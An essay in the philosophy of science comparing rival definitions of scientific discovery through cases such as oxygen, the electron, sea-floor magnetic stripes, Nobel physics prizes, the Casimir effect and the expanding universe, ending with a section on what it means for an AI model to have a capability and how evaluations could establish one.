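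One way to make this precise is to say that the essential properties a discoverer has correctly identified are sufficient at a given time if no other kind of thing known at that time has all of them. The standard therefore becomes stricter as people learn about more kinds. Schindler gives the example of negative charge. In 1897, nobody knew of any negatively charged elementary particle other than the electron. Someone who announced a new particle today and knew only that it was negative would not have discovered it, because muons and several other known particles are negative too.

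Charge alone was not quite enough even in 1897, because physicists already knew of negatively charged ions. Thomson also needed the mass-to-charge ratio, which Schindler includes in his later account of the case.

The standard gives a clearer answer for oxygen than Kuhn's does. Priestley was right that burning and several other chemical processes belong together and that they can be reversed. Schindler considers this knowledge of how oxygen behaves, not of what it is, so he credits Priestley only with the discovery-that. Lavoisier made the discovery-what because he identified oxygen as a chemical substance with a particular mass. His errors about acidity and caloric do not matter, since he did not need those beliefs to distinguish oxygen from other substances.

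This doesn't quite work as it stands, because nitrogen is also a chemical substance with a particular mass. Oxygen could be told apart largely by how it behaved. Candles burned brightly in it, for instance, and Priestley knew this as well as Lavoisier did. Lavoisier's advance was to put the gas in the right category, as a separate substance that burning bodies absorb, while Priestley thought it was air that had lost something. A discoverer seems to need both the right category and some properties that single the thing out within it.

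The word "essential" causes another problem. Chemists now define oxygen as the element whose atoms have eight protons. Nobody knew about protons in 1777, or in 1807 when Humphry Davy isolated potassium. If the number of protons were the only essential property of an element, nobody would have discovered any element before the twentieth century. Schindler can avoid this problem by counting other properties as essential, and he invites philosophers who reject essences to substitute their own account of natural kinds. Either way, the discoverer must know enough genuine properties of the thing to tell it apart from other things.

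Distinguishing something from everything known also does not guarantee that it is distinct from everything that exists. In the early 1840s the Swedish chemist Carl Gustaf Mosander announced a new element, didymium, which differed from all the elements chemists knew. In 1885 Carl Auer von Welsbach separated it into two elements, praseodymium and neodymium. Schindler's definition does not make Mosander the discoverer of didymium, because no such element exists. But Mosander could not have known this just because his sample matched no known element.

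### Stripes on the sea floor

Schindler thinks the magnetic stripes of the sea floor are a better example of an unexpected discovery than oxygen, because their discovery doesn't depend on the purity of a sample. In the 1950s Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography mapped the magnetic field over the Pacific off the west coast of the United States. They found long bands, running roughly north to south, in which the field was alternately stronger and weaker than expected. Geophysicists call these differences positive and negative anomalies.

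Mason and Raff tried to explain the positive anomalies by supposing that basalt bodies of various shapes lay under the sea floor. Such bodies should have affected the shape of the sea floor and the way seismic waves travel through it, but surveys found no sign of either effect. According to Schindler, all the early models ignored the negative anomalies. In 1961 Raff still called the meaning of the bands a mystery.

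Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, found the explanation by combining two ideas. One was that new sea floor forms along ocean ridges, where molten rock rises, and then moves away on both sides. The other was that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. As the rock cools, its magnetic minerals record the direction of the field. Rock that formed when the field pointed as it does now adds to today's field and produces a positive anomaly, while rock that formed when the field was reversed produces a negative one. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Paving the Seafloor* compares the ocean crust to a tape recorder.

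The width of a stripe depends on how fast the sea floor moves and how long the field keeps one direction. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 3 cm a year and the field does not reverse for a million years, the stripe will be 30 km wide. The stripes later became crucial evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates.

Schindler concludes that Mason and Raff discovered that the pattern exists but did not discover the pattern itself, because they misdescribed it and left out half of what makes it a pattern. Vine, Matthews and Morley described it correctly in 1963, but Mason and Raff had found it years earlier, so nobody made the whole discovery alone.

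The US Geological Survey's *Magnetic stripes and isotopic clocks* gives a simpler history, in which oceanographers discovered the stripes in the 1950s and Vine, Matthews and Morley later interpreted them. This seems at least as natural. Mason and Raff's survey had recorded a pattern of bands unlike anything known on land, which was enough to tell it apart at the time. They mainly lacked an explanation of how the pattern formed. Schindler's definition requires only properties that identify a thing, not its cause, so he could have credited them with more understanding. The case shows how easy it is to confuse understanding what something is with understanding why it is there.

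### Thirty-three discoveries that won a Nobel prize

A few examples cannot show how common Kuhn's two types are, so Schindler (2025) examined every Nobel Prize in Physics from 1972 to 2024. He began with 1972 because the Nobel Foundation's published explanatory documents go back no further.

Each prize has a short official citation stating what it is for, or two if it rewards two separate contributions. The 53 prizes had 71 citations between them. Schindler judged that 33 of these honoured the discovery of a natural kind or of a new property of one. He set aside the other 38, of which 27 were for instruments and techniques, 10 for general theoretical work and one for modelling the Earth's climate.

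For each of the 33 discoveries, Schindler recorded when someone first observed the thing and when someone first conceived of it correctly. He then read the Nobel documents and coded whether they described the discovery as surprising, expected or revolutionary. A second person coded the descriptions independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

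Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. For example, if they agreed on 93% of cases and chance would produce 50%, kappa would be 0.86. Schindler reports a kappa of 0.862 for surprising or expected and 0.832 for revolutionary. Researchers usually regard both values as excellent.

The dates of prediction and observation did not always determine the type of discovery. James Bjorken predicted in 1967 how electrons would scatter if protons contained smaller parts, but the experimenters who saw this pattern in 1968 were not looking for it and asked him to interpret it afterwards. Schindler classed this evidence for quarks as observed first. He also classed 51 Pegasi b, the first planet found around a star like the Sun, as observed first. Astronomers knew what a planet was, but this one was the size of Jupiter and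 so close to its star that many suspected they were seeing spots or pulsations on the star instead.

| | Observed first | Predicted first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discoveries | 19 | 14 |
| Described as surprising | 19 | 1 |
| Described as expected | 0 | 13 |
| Described as revolutionary | 14 | 7 |
| Median years between observation and correct conception | 1 | 38 |
| Median years from completed discovery to prize | 15.5 | 7 |

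Schindler found that scientists had an at least partly correct conception before the prize in every case but one. The exception was Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller's 1986 discovery of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. They received the prize the next year. Philip Anderson had proposed an explanation, but most physicists now think it inadequate. Schindler suggests that Anderson's explanation may have persuaded the committee, or that the committee required less understanding because superconductivity was already familiar.

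The result for "revolutionary" does not fit Kuhn well. He thought that only unexpected discoveries bring about a revolution, yet the Nobel documents use such language for 50% of the predicted ones. The rate is higher for unexpected discoveries, at 74%, but the samples are small. If the description were unrelated to the type of discovery, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

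Some of the other results are less informative than they look. If every discovery includes an observation and a correct conception, one must come first unless they happen together, so all 33 cases were likely to fit one of the two types. The almost perfect match with "surprising" and "expected" is also partly a result of the method. Schindler says he dealt with the difficult cases by looking closely at the Nobel documents, including how they described the discoveries, so he used some of the same descriptions to classify the discoveries and to test the classification.

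When observation came first, understanding usually followed soon after. In six cases both came in the same year, although physicists took 46 years to explain ordinary superconductivity. Schindler attributes the much longer gap in the predicted cases to the difficulty of the experiments.

Unexpected discoveries wait longer for the prize, and Schindler takes this as a sign that scientists were less certain what they had found. The discoverers' recollections support him. Didier Queloz, who found 51 Pegasi b with Michel Mayor, recalled a "wave of skepticism". Martin Perl, who discovered the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, described several years of confusion about his data.

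But the committee may also wait for other reasons. When physicists have anticipated a particle for decades, they already know why it matters, whereas the importance of a surprise may take years to emerge. The committee has reason to hurry if an ageing theorist's prediction has just been confirmed, because it does not award the prize posthumously. This urgency can explain only some of the difference, since nine of the fourteen prizes for predicted discoveries went to experimenters alone.

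### What the prizes are evidence of

Schindler argues that the timing of the prizes supports Kuhn's requirement. If observing something were enough to discover it, the committee should sometimes have rewarded an observation before anyone understood it, but it almost never did.

However, a prize committee may have its own reasons for waiting. All 33 discoveries also had at least one living contributor when the committee gave the prize, but nobody concludes that a discovery requires a living discoverer, because this is a rule of the prize. A cautious committee might likewise wait for an explanation because explanations expose mistakes, even if it thought the discovery had been complete for years. To tell these possibilities apart, Schindler would need to find out whether scientists called something a discovery when they had observed it but did not yet understand it. A sample of prizewinners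 contains almost no such cases.

Two cases in the sample suggest different conclusions about whether the prize committee waits for understanding. For decades, experiments detected far fewer neutrinos from the Sun than theory predicted. Raymond Davis and Masatoshi Koshiba, who had led such experiments, received their prize in 2002, only after other physicists had confirmed that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth. The committee seems to have waited for the explanation. James Cronin and Val Fitch, however, received their prize in 1980 for finding in 1964 that the decay of particles called kaons violates a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa had published the correct explanation in 1973, but experiments did not fully confirm it until 2001. A correct conception therefore existed by the time of the prize, as Schindler's method requires, but nobody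 yet knew that it was correct.

Much also depends on what Schindler counts as a conception. He includes the 2011 prize, which went to astronomers who found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Physicists still do not know what drives the acceleration. If knowing that the expansion is accelerating is enough, the requirement is easy to meet, since it demands little more than a correct description of the observation. If a conception must include the cause, this discovery should be another exception, and so should that of Bednorz and Müller, who knew that their material was a superconductor but not why.

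The choice of prizewinners raises a different problem. Of the 33 citations, 21 were for experimenters only, 8 for theorists only and 4 for both. Hahn won a Nobel Prize for nuclear fission and Meitner did not, although her work was essential to understanding it. Schindler thinks that the committee often distributes credit unfairly. An anonymous reviewer asked why he did not conclude instead that Kuhn was wrong. Schindler answers that whether a correct conception existed at the time does not depend on whom the committee honours.

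That answer is correct, since a committee can overlook someone whose work was necessary, but it also weakens Schindler's case. If the committee's choice of people is poor evidence of what discovery requires, it is not clear why its choice of dates should be much better evidence. He also acknowledges that the Nobel prizes may reflect unusually high standards and that he studied only physics.

The prizes might matter more on the historian Simon Schaffer's view of discovery. He treats it as a status that research communities grant to certain events, often when no single event at a particular time and place fits the description. The Nobel committee takes part in granting this status. If Schaffer is right, Schindler's data are good evidence of how physicists use the word "discovery" in its most ceremonial sense, but still not of what an experimenter must know to be entitled to claim that something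 exists.

Kuhn's requirement is more plausible if the amount of understanding it demands depends on what the discoverer claims to have found. Satellites recorded the first known gamma-ray bursts, short flashes of high-energy radiation from space, in 1967. Astronomers established only in 1997 that such bursts come from far outside our galaxy. Before then, they could tell the bursts apart from everything they knew, so they were entitled to claim the discovery of a new kind of flash, but not of explosions in distant galaxies.

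## Rival definitions of discovery

Kuhn thought historians often cannot say who discovered something or exactly when. Hudson (2001), in *Discoveries, When and By Whom?*, replies that Kuhn reached this conclusion only because he never said how well a discoverer must understand the thing discovered. Hudson and several other philosophers have proposed definitions meant to give clearer answers. They still disagree about familiar cases, partly because they set different standards of evidence and differ on who deserves the credit.

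### Achinstein: the first to know

Achinstein's definition, which Schindler quotes in *Scientific Discovery*, is that a person discovered X if and only if they were the first in some group "to be in an epistemic situation necessary for discovering X". Someone is in that situation if they know that X exists from observing X or its direct effects. The observations must be among both the causes of their belief and their reasons for it.

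The discoverer can be wrong about almost everything else. Thomson, for example, thought that electrons had fixed positions in the atom and that atoms contained nothing else. Achinstein still counts him as knowing that electrons exist, because he knew that cathode rays contain charged particles much smaller than molecules, and he knew their approximate mass-to-charge ratio. Those particles are electrons, so Thomson knew of things that "happen to be electrons", whatever he called them. If Smith is right that the evidence of 1897 left some of this open, Achinstein would have to date the discovery to about 1899, but he could keep his definition.

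Schindler objects that Thomson inferred these facts rather than observing them, and that to infer them he needed some idea of what the rays were, which Achinstein's definition doesn't mention. Schindler also asks why Plücker, Hertz, Perrin and Lenard did not discover the electron, since they had observed direct effects of electrons before Thomson did.

Achinstein has a good reason to exclude Hertz as the electron's discoverer, since Hertz thought the rays were a process in the ether and so did not believe in the particles. Hittorf is harder to exclude. In 1869 he knew that something was travelling in straight lines from the cathode. Those travelling things were electrons, so by Achinstein's reasoning Hittorf knew that electrons exist almost thirty years before Thomson. To avoid this result, Achinstein would have to say how specific the discoverer's knowledge must be.

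### Hudson: a description that picks the thing out

Hudson's definition addresses this directly. Someone discovers an object X if they meet four conditions:

1. They have a "base description" of X, which is good enough to identify it.
2. They demonstrate materially that something satisfies this description.
3. What they find is new to a particular community.
4. What they have described and demonstrated really is X.

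A base description can identify X without capturing what X fundamentally is. Hudson's example is Sudbury, an Ontario town with an enormous model of a Canadian nickel coin. You can identify Sudbury as "the town with the giant nickel", although it would still be Sudbury if someone moved the coin to Toronto. A base description can also be partly false. At a party, you can pick out Tom as the man with the martini even if his glass contains ginger ale.

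According to Hudson, Priestley's base description of oxygen was a highly respirable and combustible kind of air that is part of the atmosphere. (Oxygen doesn't burn but makes other things burn, so this description is slightly false, but it works.) Priestley demonstrated it by showing that his gas was not carbon dioxide and by repeating the nitric oxide test. Hudson therefore thinks Priestley's belief in phlogiston is irrelevant. He gives priority to Scheele, who met the conditions earlier, but is willing to let historians settle that.

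Schindler thinks such descriptions are too superficial for science. He argues that the way cathode rays behave in an electric field is enough to identify cathode rays, but not electrons. Hudson can reply that a base description has to rule out the relevant alternatives, and that in 1897 a mass-to-charge ratio a thousand times smaller than hydrogen's ruled out every known ion. This makes Hudson's position close to Schindler's, except that Schindler wants the identifying properties to be essential. The difference matters in practice because an electron always keeps its charge, while Sudbury's coin identifies the town only as long as nobody moves it.

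Duerr and Holmes Mills (2023), in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, complain that Hudson never says how much falsehood a base description may contain. They cite the ether, for which physicists before 1905 seemed to have plenty of material demonstration. Hudson's fourth condition excludes the ether because the ether does not exist, but a physicist in 1890 could not have tested for that condition. He could check only whether he had a workable description and good experimental evidence, and he might reasonably have thought that he had both. This seems the right result, because it lets us say that he was entitled to his claim even though it was false.

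The novelty condition is less successful. Hudson suggests that a discovery must be new to everyone who has ever lived, so two people who find the same thing independently cannot both be discoverers unless they find it at the same moment. Duerr and Holmes Mills point out that scientists normally share the credit in such cases. Hudson could require novelty only within a smaller community without changing what he requires as evidence.

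### McArthur and the Casimir effect

In 1948 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Casimir predicted that two uncharged mirrors in a vacuum would attract each other. According to quantum theory, the electromagnetic field in empty space fluctuates even at absolute zero, and the mirrors restrict the fluctuations that can occur between them. For perfectly reflecting parallel plates, the force F on an area A is

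F/A = π²ħc/(240a⁴)

where a is the distance between the plates, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At a distance of one thousandth of a millimetre, this gives a pressure of about 0.0013 pascals, roughly a hundred-millionth of atmospheric pressure. Halving the distance makes the force sixteen times stronger.

Such a small force is hard to measure. Marcus Sparnaay tried in 1958, but his uncertainty was about as large as the effect. Steven Lamoreaux first confirmed the effect convincingly in the late 1990s, using a flat plate and a curved surface because two flat plates are hard to keep parallel.

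Daniel McArthur thinks that Casimir discovered the Casimir effect and Lamoreaux only confirmed it. Achinstein's and Hudson's definitions seem to favour Lamoreaux, since he was the first to demonstrate the effect, and McArthur takes this as a reason to revise them. On his definition, the discoverer of X is the first person to describe it with correct mathematical relations, even if that person's explanation of those relations is wrong. McArthur draws on structural realism, the view that when scientists replace a successful theory, its mathematical relations survive even if its account of what lies behind them does not. The effect suits this view because physicists can also derive the force from interactions between fluctuating charges in the plates, without attributing it to the energy of empty space.

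It is less clear when Casimir made his discovery. Schindler quotes McArthur as saying that we can identify Casimir as the discoverer "after this confirmation of the effect". That would mean waiting until the 1990s to credit him for what he did in 1948. Duerr and Holmes Mills instead read McArthur as allowing a discovery before anyone has observed the thing, provided the discoverer derives it from already well-confirmed relations. On that reading, Casimir could have claimed the discovery in 1948.

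Schindler doubts that physicists regard Casimir as the discoverer, and says McArthur offers little evidence that they do. An effect may carry a theorist's name simply because people needed a name for it before anyone had observed it. McArthur also cites the Higgs boson, but the official citation for the 2013 Nobel Prize counts against him, because it honours Higgs and Englert for the "theoretical discovery of a mechanism" and credits ATLAS and CMS with discovering the particle.

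McArthur's definition also has a narrow range, because few theories in biology, psychology or medicine have enough mathematics for it to apply. Duerr and Holmes Mills think it absurd to conclude that people rarely discover anything in those fields. McArthur can answer that he revised the earlier definitions to deal with the mathematical sciences, but that would make his definition a proposal about how to credit successful predictions in physics rather than a general definition of discovery.

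### Results that change a field

Duerr and Holmes Mills want a definition that covers laws, processes and theorems as well as objects, and that explains why scientists value discoveries. They call their proposal the "change-driver" account. A scientific result is a discovery if it has significantly advanced its field by meeting three conditions:

1. It solves a well-defined problem or raises one.
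2. There is sufficient justification for it.
3. It extends, deepens or corrects what scientists know, or adds something entirely new.

A new concept such as energy fails the first condition because scientists invent it and then see whether it is useful. Speculations about other universes fail the second, however important they would be if true. A replication usually fails the third because it is meant to check a result scientists already have. The conditions are not always easy to apply. Duerr and Holmes Mills list Mendeleev's periodic table as an example of what can count as a discovery, but later say that classifications, including this one, are not discoveries.

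The account also divides discoveries by the problem they address. Dirac was trying to make sense of a solution to his equation that seemed to describe a positively charged electron, while Anderson was trying to explain a track in a cloud chamber. Duerr and Holmes Mills therefore say that Dirac made a theoretical discovery and Anderson an empirical one. Other definitions have to choose between them or combine their work. A "synthetic" discovery shows that a theoretical idea explains, or fails to explain, certain observations.

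Duerr and Holmes Mills require other scientists to take up a discoverer's result, but they do not require the discoverer to be first. Unpublished work may be a private discovery, but it becomes a scientific one only when it affects what a community knows. They use this requirement to explain why astronomers celebrated the first planets found around other stars and pay little attention to most new ones. They also say that the later planets have less claim to be discoveries, which is odd, because finding a planet that nobody knew about is no less a discovery when the planet is unimportant.

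A more serious problem is that the account leaves historians to choose the standard of justification. By today's standards, nobody discovered phlogiston, because belief in it is unjustified, but by eighteenth-century standards someone may have. Duerr and Holmes Mills welcome this flexibility because it lets realists and anti-realists use the same definition. But the account treats a question about what exists as a question about how much justification to demand. Chemists in 1770 had evidence for phlogiston but were wrong, and we know this because we have more evidence, not stricter standards.

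### Who discovered the expanding universe?

In 1917 Einstein applied general relativity, his theory of gravity, to the universe as a whole. He assumed that the universe does not change over time, and he added a term to his equations to balance the attraction of matter. The Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter soon proposed a model that contained no matter. In this model, light from distant objects would be redshifted, meaning shifted to longer wavelengths.

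The American astronomer Vesto Slipher measured the spectra of spiral nebulae, which astronomers later recognised as galaxies. By 1917 he had results for 25 of them. Most had redshifts, which suggested that they were moving away much faster than stars normally move.

In 1922 the Russian mathematician Alexander Friedmann showed that Einstein's equations allow many expanding universes, but he made no attempt to connect them with observations. The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître found similar solutions independently in 1927. He proposed that our own universe is expanding and carries the galaxies apart. From this he derived that a galaxy's speed v should be approximately proportional to its distance d:

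v = Hd

Lemaître used existing measurements to estimate H, but they were too scattered to confirm the relation. He published in French in a little-read Belgian journal. A friend got Einstein to read the paper, and Einstein called the idea abominable when he met Lemaître later that year.

In 1929 Edwin Hubble plotted the distances of galaxies, which he had measured himself, against speeds that came mostly from Slipher. The points fell roughly along a straight line. Two years later he and Milton Humason published better data that persuaded most astronomers that the relation was real. Hubble never clearly accepted that it meant the universe was expanding. That interpretation spread after 1930, when Lemaître reminded the British astronomer Arthur Eddington of a paper Lemaître had sent him years earlier. Eddington had forgotten it, and now publicised it.

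Most astronomers accepted the expanding universe by 1933, but the evidence still had a serious gap. Hubble's value of H was about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years). If the galaxies had always moved at their present speeds, they would all have been together at a time 1/H ago, or only about 2 billion years. Radioactive dating suggested that the Earth was older. Fritz Zwicky had also proposed a rival explanation of the redshifts in 1929, in which light loses energy as it travels, and he too derived a redshift proportional to distance.

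In 2018 members of the International Astronomical Union voted to rename Hubble's law the Hubble–Lemaître law, with 78% in favour. Duerr and Holmes Mills think this runs together three achievements:

- **The relation between redshift and distance.** They credit this to Slipher, Hubble and Humason, and would name the law after them.
- **Its interpretation.** Lemaître discovered that an expanding universe would explain the relation.
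- **The establishment of the expansion.** Many researchers did this together in the 1950s or 1960s. Duerr and Holmes Mills regard it as a long process of consolidation that included several discoveries but was not itself one.

In *The Discovery of the Expanding Universe*, an earlier version of the argument, Holmes (2023) also included the Swedish astronomer Knut Lundmark, who had found a relation between redshift and distance before Hubble, in the law's name. In the later paper, Duerr and Holmes Mills exclude him because he made errors, relied on one way of measuring distance, and did not convince his contemporaries. The change is reasonable, but it shows the account depends a good deal on historical judgement.

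According to Duerr and Holmes Mills, none of the rival definitions identifies anyone as the discoverer of the universe's expansion. Schindler's definition requires both observation and a correct conception, and Hubble and Lemaître each lacked one of these. It also requires essential properties, and expansion is not essential to being a universe. Hudson's fails because nobody had good enough evidence for expansion over the alternatives. McArthur's fails because general relativity had not yet passed enough tests for anyone to rely on its equations at the scale of the universe.

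Duerr and Holmes Mills take this as a sign that the other definitions are defective. They have a point about essential properties, but Hudson's definition seems to give the right answer. If nobody could rule out the alternatives in 1930, nobody was yet entitled to claim to have discovered the expansion. Duerr and Holmes Mills accept much the same view of the evidence when they say that the expansion was established in the 1950s or 1960s. They also offer a better way to credit people for earlier partial results.

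Their requirement that others take up the work is also easier to defend as a rule about credit. They say Lemaître's discovery was only potential until Eddington publicised it and Hubble's data supported it. Hubble's data improved the evidence, but Eddington's publicity did not, since Lemaître's argument was as good in 1927, when almost nobody had read it, as it was in 1930.

### Discovery as a status

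Several writers agree with Schaffer that discovery is a status that a community gives to an event. Lynch and Coulter describe the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's version of this view in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*. He argues that people treat an announcement as a discovery if the reported events seem possible, the researchers can give a credible account of what they achieved, the result is true or valid, and nobody has announced it before.

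The last condition explains why a description of the laboratory work is not enough to show that it was a discovery. If two groups independently do the same experiment and get the same result, but one announces it a year earlier, the other has replicated a discovery rather than made one. For the same reason, Brannigan holds that a computer program that rederives an established result has not discovered it.

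Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas are Brannigan's main historical case. Historians have wondered why scientists neglected such important work for decades after Mendel published it in 1866, and have blamed his mathematics, his low status or the obscurity of the journal. In *The Reification of Mendel*, Brannigan finds these explanations unconvincing. He argues that Mendel's paper was about whether crossing plants can produce new species. If so, the paper became the founding discovery of genetics only when later biologists read it that way.

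Gross makes a similar claim in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?* about a dispute between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over who discovered TRF, a brain hormone. Gross holds that there was no objective moment of discovery for historians to find, because scientists decide the matter by how they read the published articles. Schaffer criticises Kuhn on related grounds for judging the candidates for the discovery of oxygen by his own standard instead of asking how chemists at the time assigned the credit.

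Brannigan's account plausibly explains how people become known as discoverers, but it explains less well what they have to find. French physicists treated N-rays as a discovery in 1903. If a discovery were only a status, Blondlot would have discovered N-rays and later lost the discovery. Brannigan can reply that the status depends on people regarding the result as true, so they withdraw it when they change their minds. But the physicists changed their minds because Blondlot's readings stayed the same when Wood removed the prism. N-rays had not existed even while the physicists accepted them.

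Lynch and Coulter, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, compare discovering something to winning a race. Winning, unlike running, takes no time, and whether someone has won depends on the other runners and the judges. The attribution view leaves out the strength of an experimenter's evidence, which does not depend on the judges, just as a runner's speed does not.

### Discovery without deciding what is real

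Arabatzis wants to analyse discovery without deciding whether the entity is real, and he can do this without saying that discoveries are only a matter of status. His dissertation, *The Electron* (1995), follows the concept of the electron from 1891, when the word first appeared, to 1925, when physicists introduced spin. This approach, which he calls "biographical", treats the concept as something that developed over time and influenced what physicists did next, so Thomson's work in 1897 is one episode in that development.

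The approach can help historians understand why a false theory was convincing or a true one was not, which they may miss if they judge every argument by whether its conclusion turned out to be true. It also lets them distinguish good reasons from bad ones. For example, a historian can say that physicists had much better evidence for electrons in 1911 than in 1897 without being a realist about electrons.

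The proposal is less useful to someone deciding whether to believe a new claim. They want to know whether the entity exists, and the history of how other people became convinced helps only if those people had good evidence. Arabatzis could accept this, since he is offering a method for historians.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table compares the verdicts on three cases. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from the definition, rather than one reported by Schindler or by Duerr and Holmes Mills.

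| Definition | Oxygen | Electron | Casimir effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achinstein | Scheele, or Priestley in a group that did not know of Scheele's work* | Thomson, if nobody else knew first | Lamoreaux* |
| Hudson | Scheele | Thomson* | Lamoreaux* |
| Schindler | Priestley discovered that it exists, Lavoisier what it is | Thomson | Lamoreaux, using Casimir's conception* |
| McArthur | Does not clearly apply* | Unclear, since Thomson measured the ratio and did not predict it* | Casimir |
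| Duerr and Holmes Mills | Separate discoveries by Priestley and Lavoisier* | Many discoveries, including Millikan's unit of charge | Casimir's theoretical discovery and Lamoreaux's synthetic one* |
| Brannigan | Whoever chemists credited* | Whoever physicists credited, usually Thomson* | Whoever physicists credit* |
| Arabatzis | A process in which chemists came to accept it* | A process that began before Thomson and continued after him | A process in which physicists came to accept it* |

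Scheele and Priestley both isolated oxygen, and the choice between them is about credit, because who isolated it or published first doesn't affect the evidence. Priestley and Lavoisier, however, made different claims. Priestley had good evidence for a gas that supports burning better than ordinary air does, but not for his claim that it was air without phlogiston. Once we say which claim we mean, most of the disagreement about the evidence disappears. The remaining question is whether to call someone the discoverer if he was right about only the more modest claim.

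The dispute over whether earlier observers such as Hittorf discovered the electron is mainly about evidence. A shadow on the glass justified the claim that something travels in straight lines, but not that it consists of charged particles lighter than any atom. Whether Thomson should share the honour with Wiechert and Kaufmann, who obtained similar charge-to-mass ratios in the same year, is partly a question of credit and partly one of evidence. Wiechert had assumed the charge, and Kaufmann did not conclude that there were particles.

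The dispute over the Casimir effect is almost entirely about credit. Everyone agrees that Casimir derived the force and that Lamoreaux first measured it convincingly. The only question about evidence is whether a derivation could have been enough evidence for the force in 1948. Physicists who trusted quantum theory had good reason to expect it. But Casimir's calculation assumed perfect mirrors at absolute zero, and nobody had yet checked whether real metal surfaces attracted each other as strongly as he predicted.

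## What it means for an AI model to have a capability

A capability is a disposition, like the solubility of sugar, rather than a thing, like oxygen or the electron. To say that an AI model can add numbers or write malicious software is to say what it would do under certain conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that people constantly make such claims without asking what it means for a model to be able to do something.

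Showing that a model has a capability takes more evidence than showing that a species exists. One live kea proves that there are keas, but one correct sum does not prove that a model can add, because the model may have guessed or copied the answer, and one wrong sum does not prove that it can't.

Most of the models discussed here are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure uses the scores to pick the next token, adds it to the list and repeats the process. Developers first set the parameters by training the network to predict text. A prompt is the text that someone gives the finished model. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the parameters, for example to make the model refuse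 harmful requests.

### Single successes and failures

Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, including "57", its first token will correctly answer 23 + 34 about once in 50,000 attempts. It could produce the correct answer to any question by chance, but nobody would say that it can add. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes such lucky guesses by counting a task as within a model's capability only if the model solves it with at least a set minimum probability.

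Failures are just as ambiguous. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a model may fail a test item because the wording is unclear, because random token sampling produced a bad answer, or because the scoring program parsed the answer incorrectly. The paper therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items. People also fail at things they can do. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) give the example of someone who can do a handstand, but not on a shaky boat. Philosophers say that the boat "masks" the ability.

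How reliably someone must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the ability. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though he almost always fails when he tries. The philosopher Anthony Kenny thought that a single performance might be enough to establish some abilities, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. His example works because nobody could do this by luck. Similarly, a model that gives the correct sum of two unfamiliar twenty-digit numbers almost certainly did not guess, although it may fail on other pairs. If an ability is harmful, an evaluator may be concerned if the model succeeds in even one situation.

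### The conditional analysis

Philosophers since G. E. Moore in 1912 have considered the idea that a person can do something provided they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to AI models. In their analysis, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X when the best explanation of its output treats doing X as the model's goal.

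To apply this, someone has to decide which questions test for X and what counts as success. For addition, each question can be a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output is their sum. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking tokens.

Harding and Sharadin think that most researchers use a simpler definition without the "if". On that definition, a model can do X when it reliably gets the right answers in some set of conditions. But suppose a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but this is no evidence that it can add, because it was repeating the number it was given.

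"Trying", in this analysis, does not require the model to want or intend anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a test that looks only at behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes when someone alters a part of the prompt that matters to X.
2. It stays the same when someone alters a part that doesn't matter to X.

If the prompt asks for 24 + 34 instead, a model that is adding will answer 58, but a model that is following the instruction to output 57 will still answer 57. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57 by chance, but rewording the question will probably change its answer.

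An output can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a model might add each column of digits correctly but forget to carry from the units, so that it answers 51 to 23 + 38. If it answers 52 when the question changes to 24 + 38, and still answers 51 when only the wording changes, its output is a failed attempt at addition.

This example also shows a weakness in the analysis. "Adding without carrying" explains the model's answers better than "adding" does. If we use the best explanation to determine what the model was trying to do, an evaluator could ignore its wrong answers on the grounds that they were not attempts to add. The model would then be scored only on the 55% of two-digit sums that need no carrying from the units, and it would get them all right. The behavioural test avoids this by counting the wrong answers as attempts. In practice, it seems safer to rely on a fixed test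 than on someone's judgement of the best explanation.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test also cannot distinguish two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour, and that it doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the text matters. In such cases, they think researchers may have to look inside the model to find out what it is doing.

### The evidence the analysis asks for

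The analysis leads to a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as success at X, and prepare many questions.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that are not attempts at X, using a test chosen in advance.
4. Conclude that the model can do X if it reliably succeeds in its remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions.

If no set of conditions produces reliable success, the model can't do X. But an evaluator can try only a few of the possible prompts, so it is much harder to show that a model can't do X than to show that it can.

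Even the positive conclusion may rest on little evidence if the evaluator has discarded most of the outputs. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 outputs count as attempts, and all 10 are correct. The success rate is 100%, but a model that succeeds in only 75% of its attempts would still get all 10 right about 6% of the time. The 10 questions may also be unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

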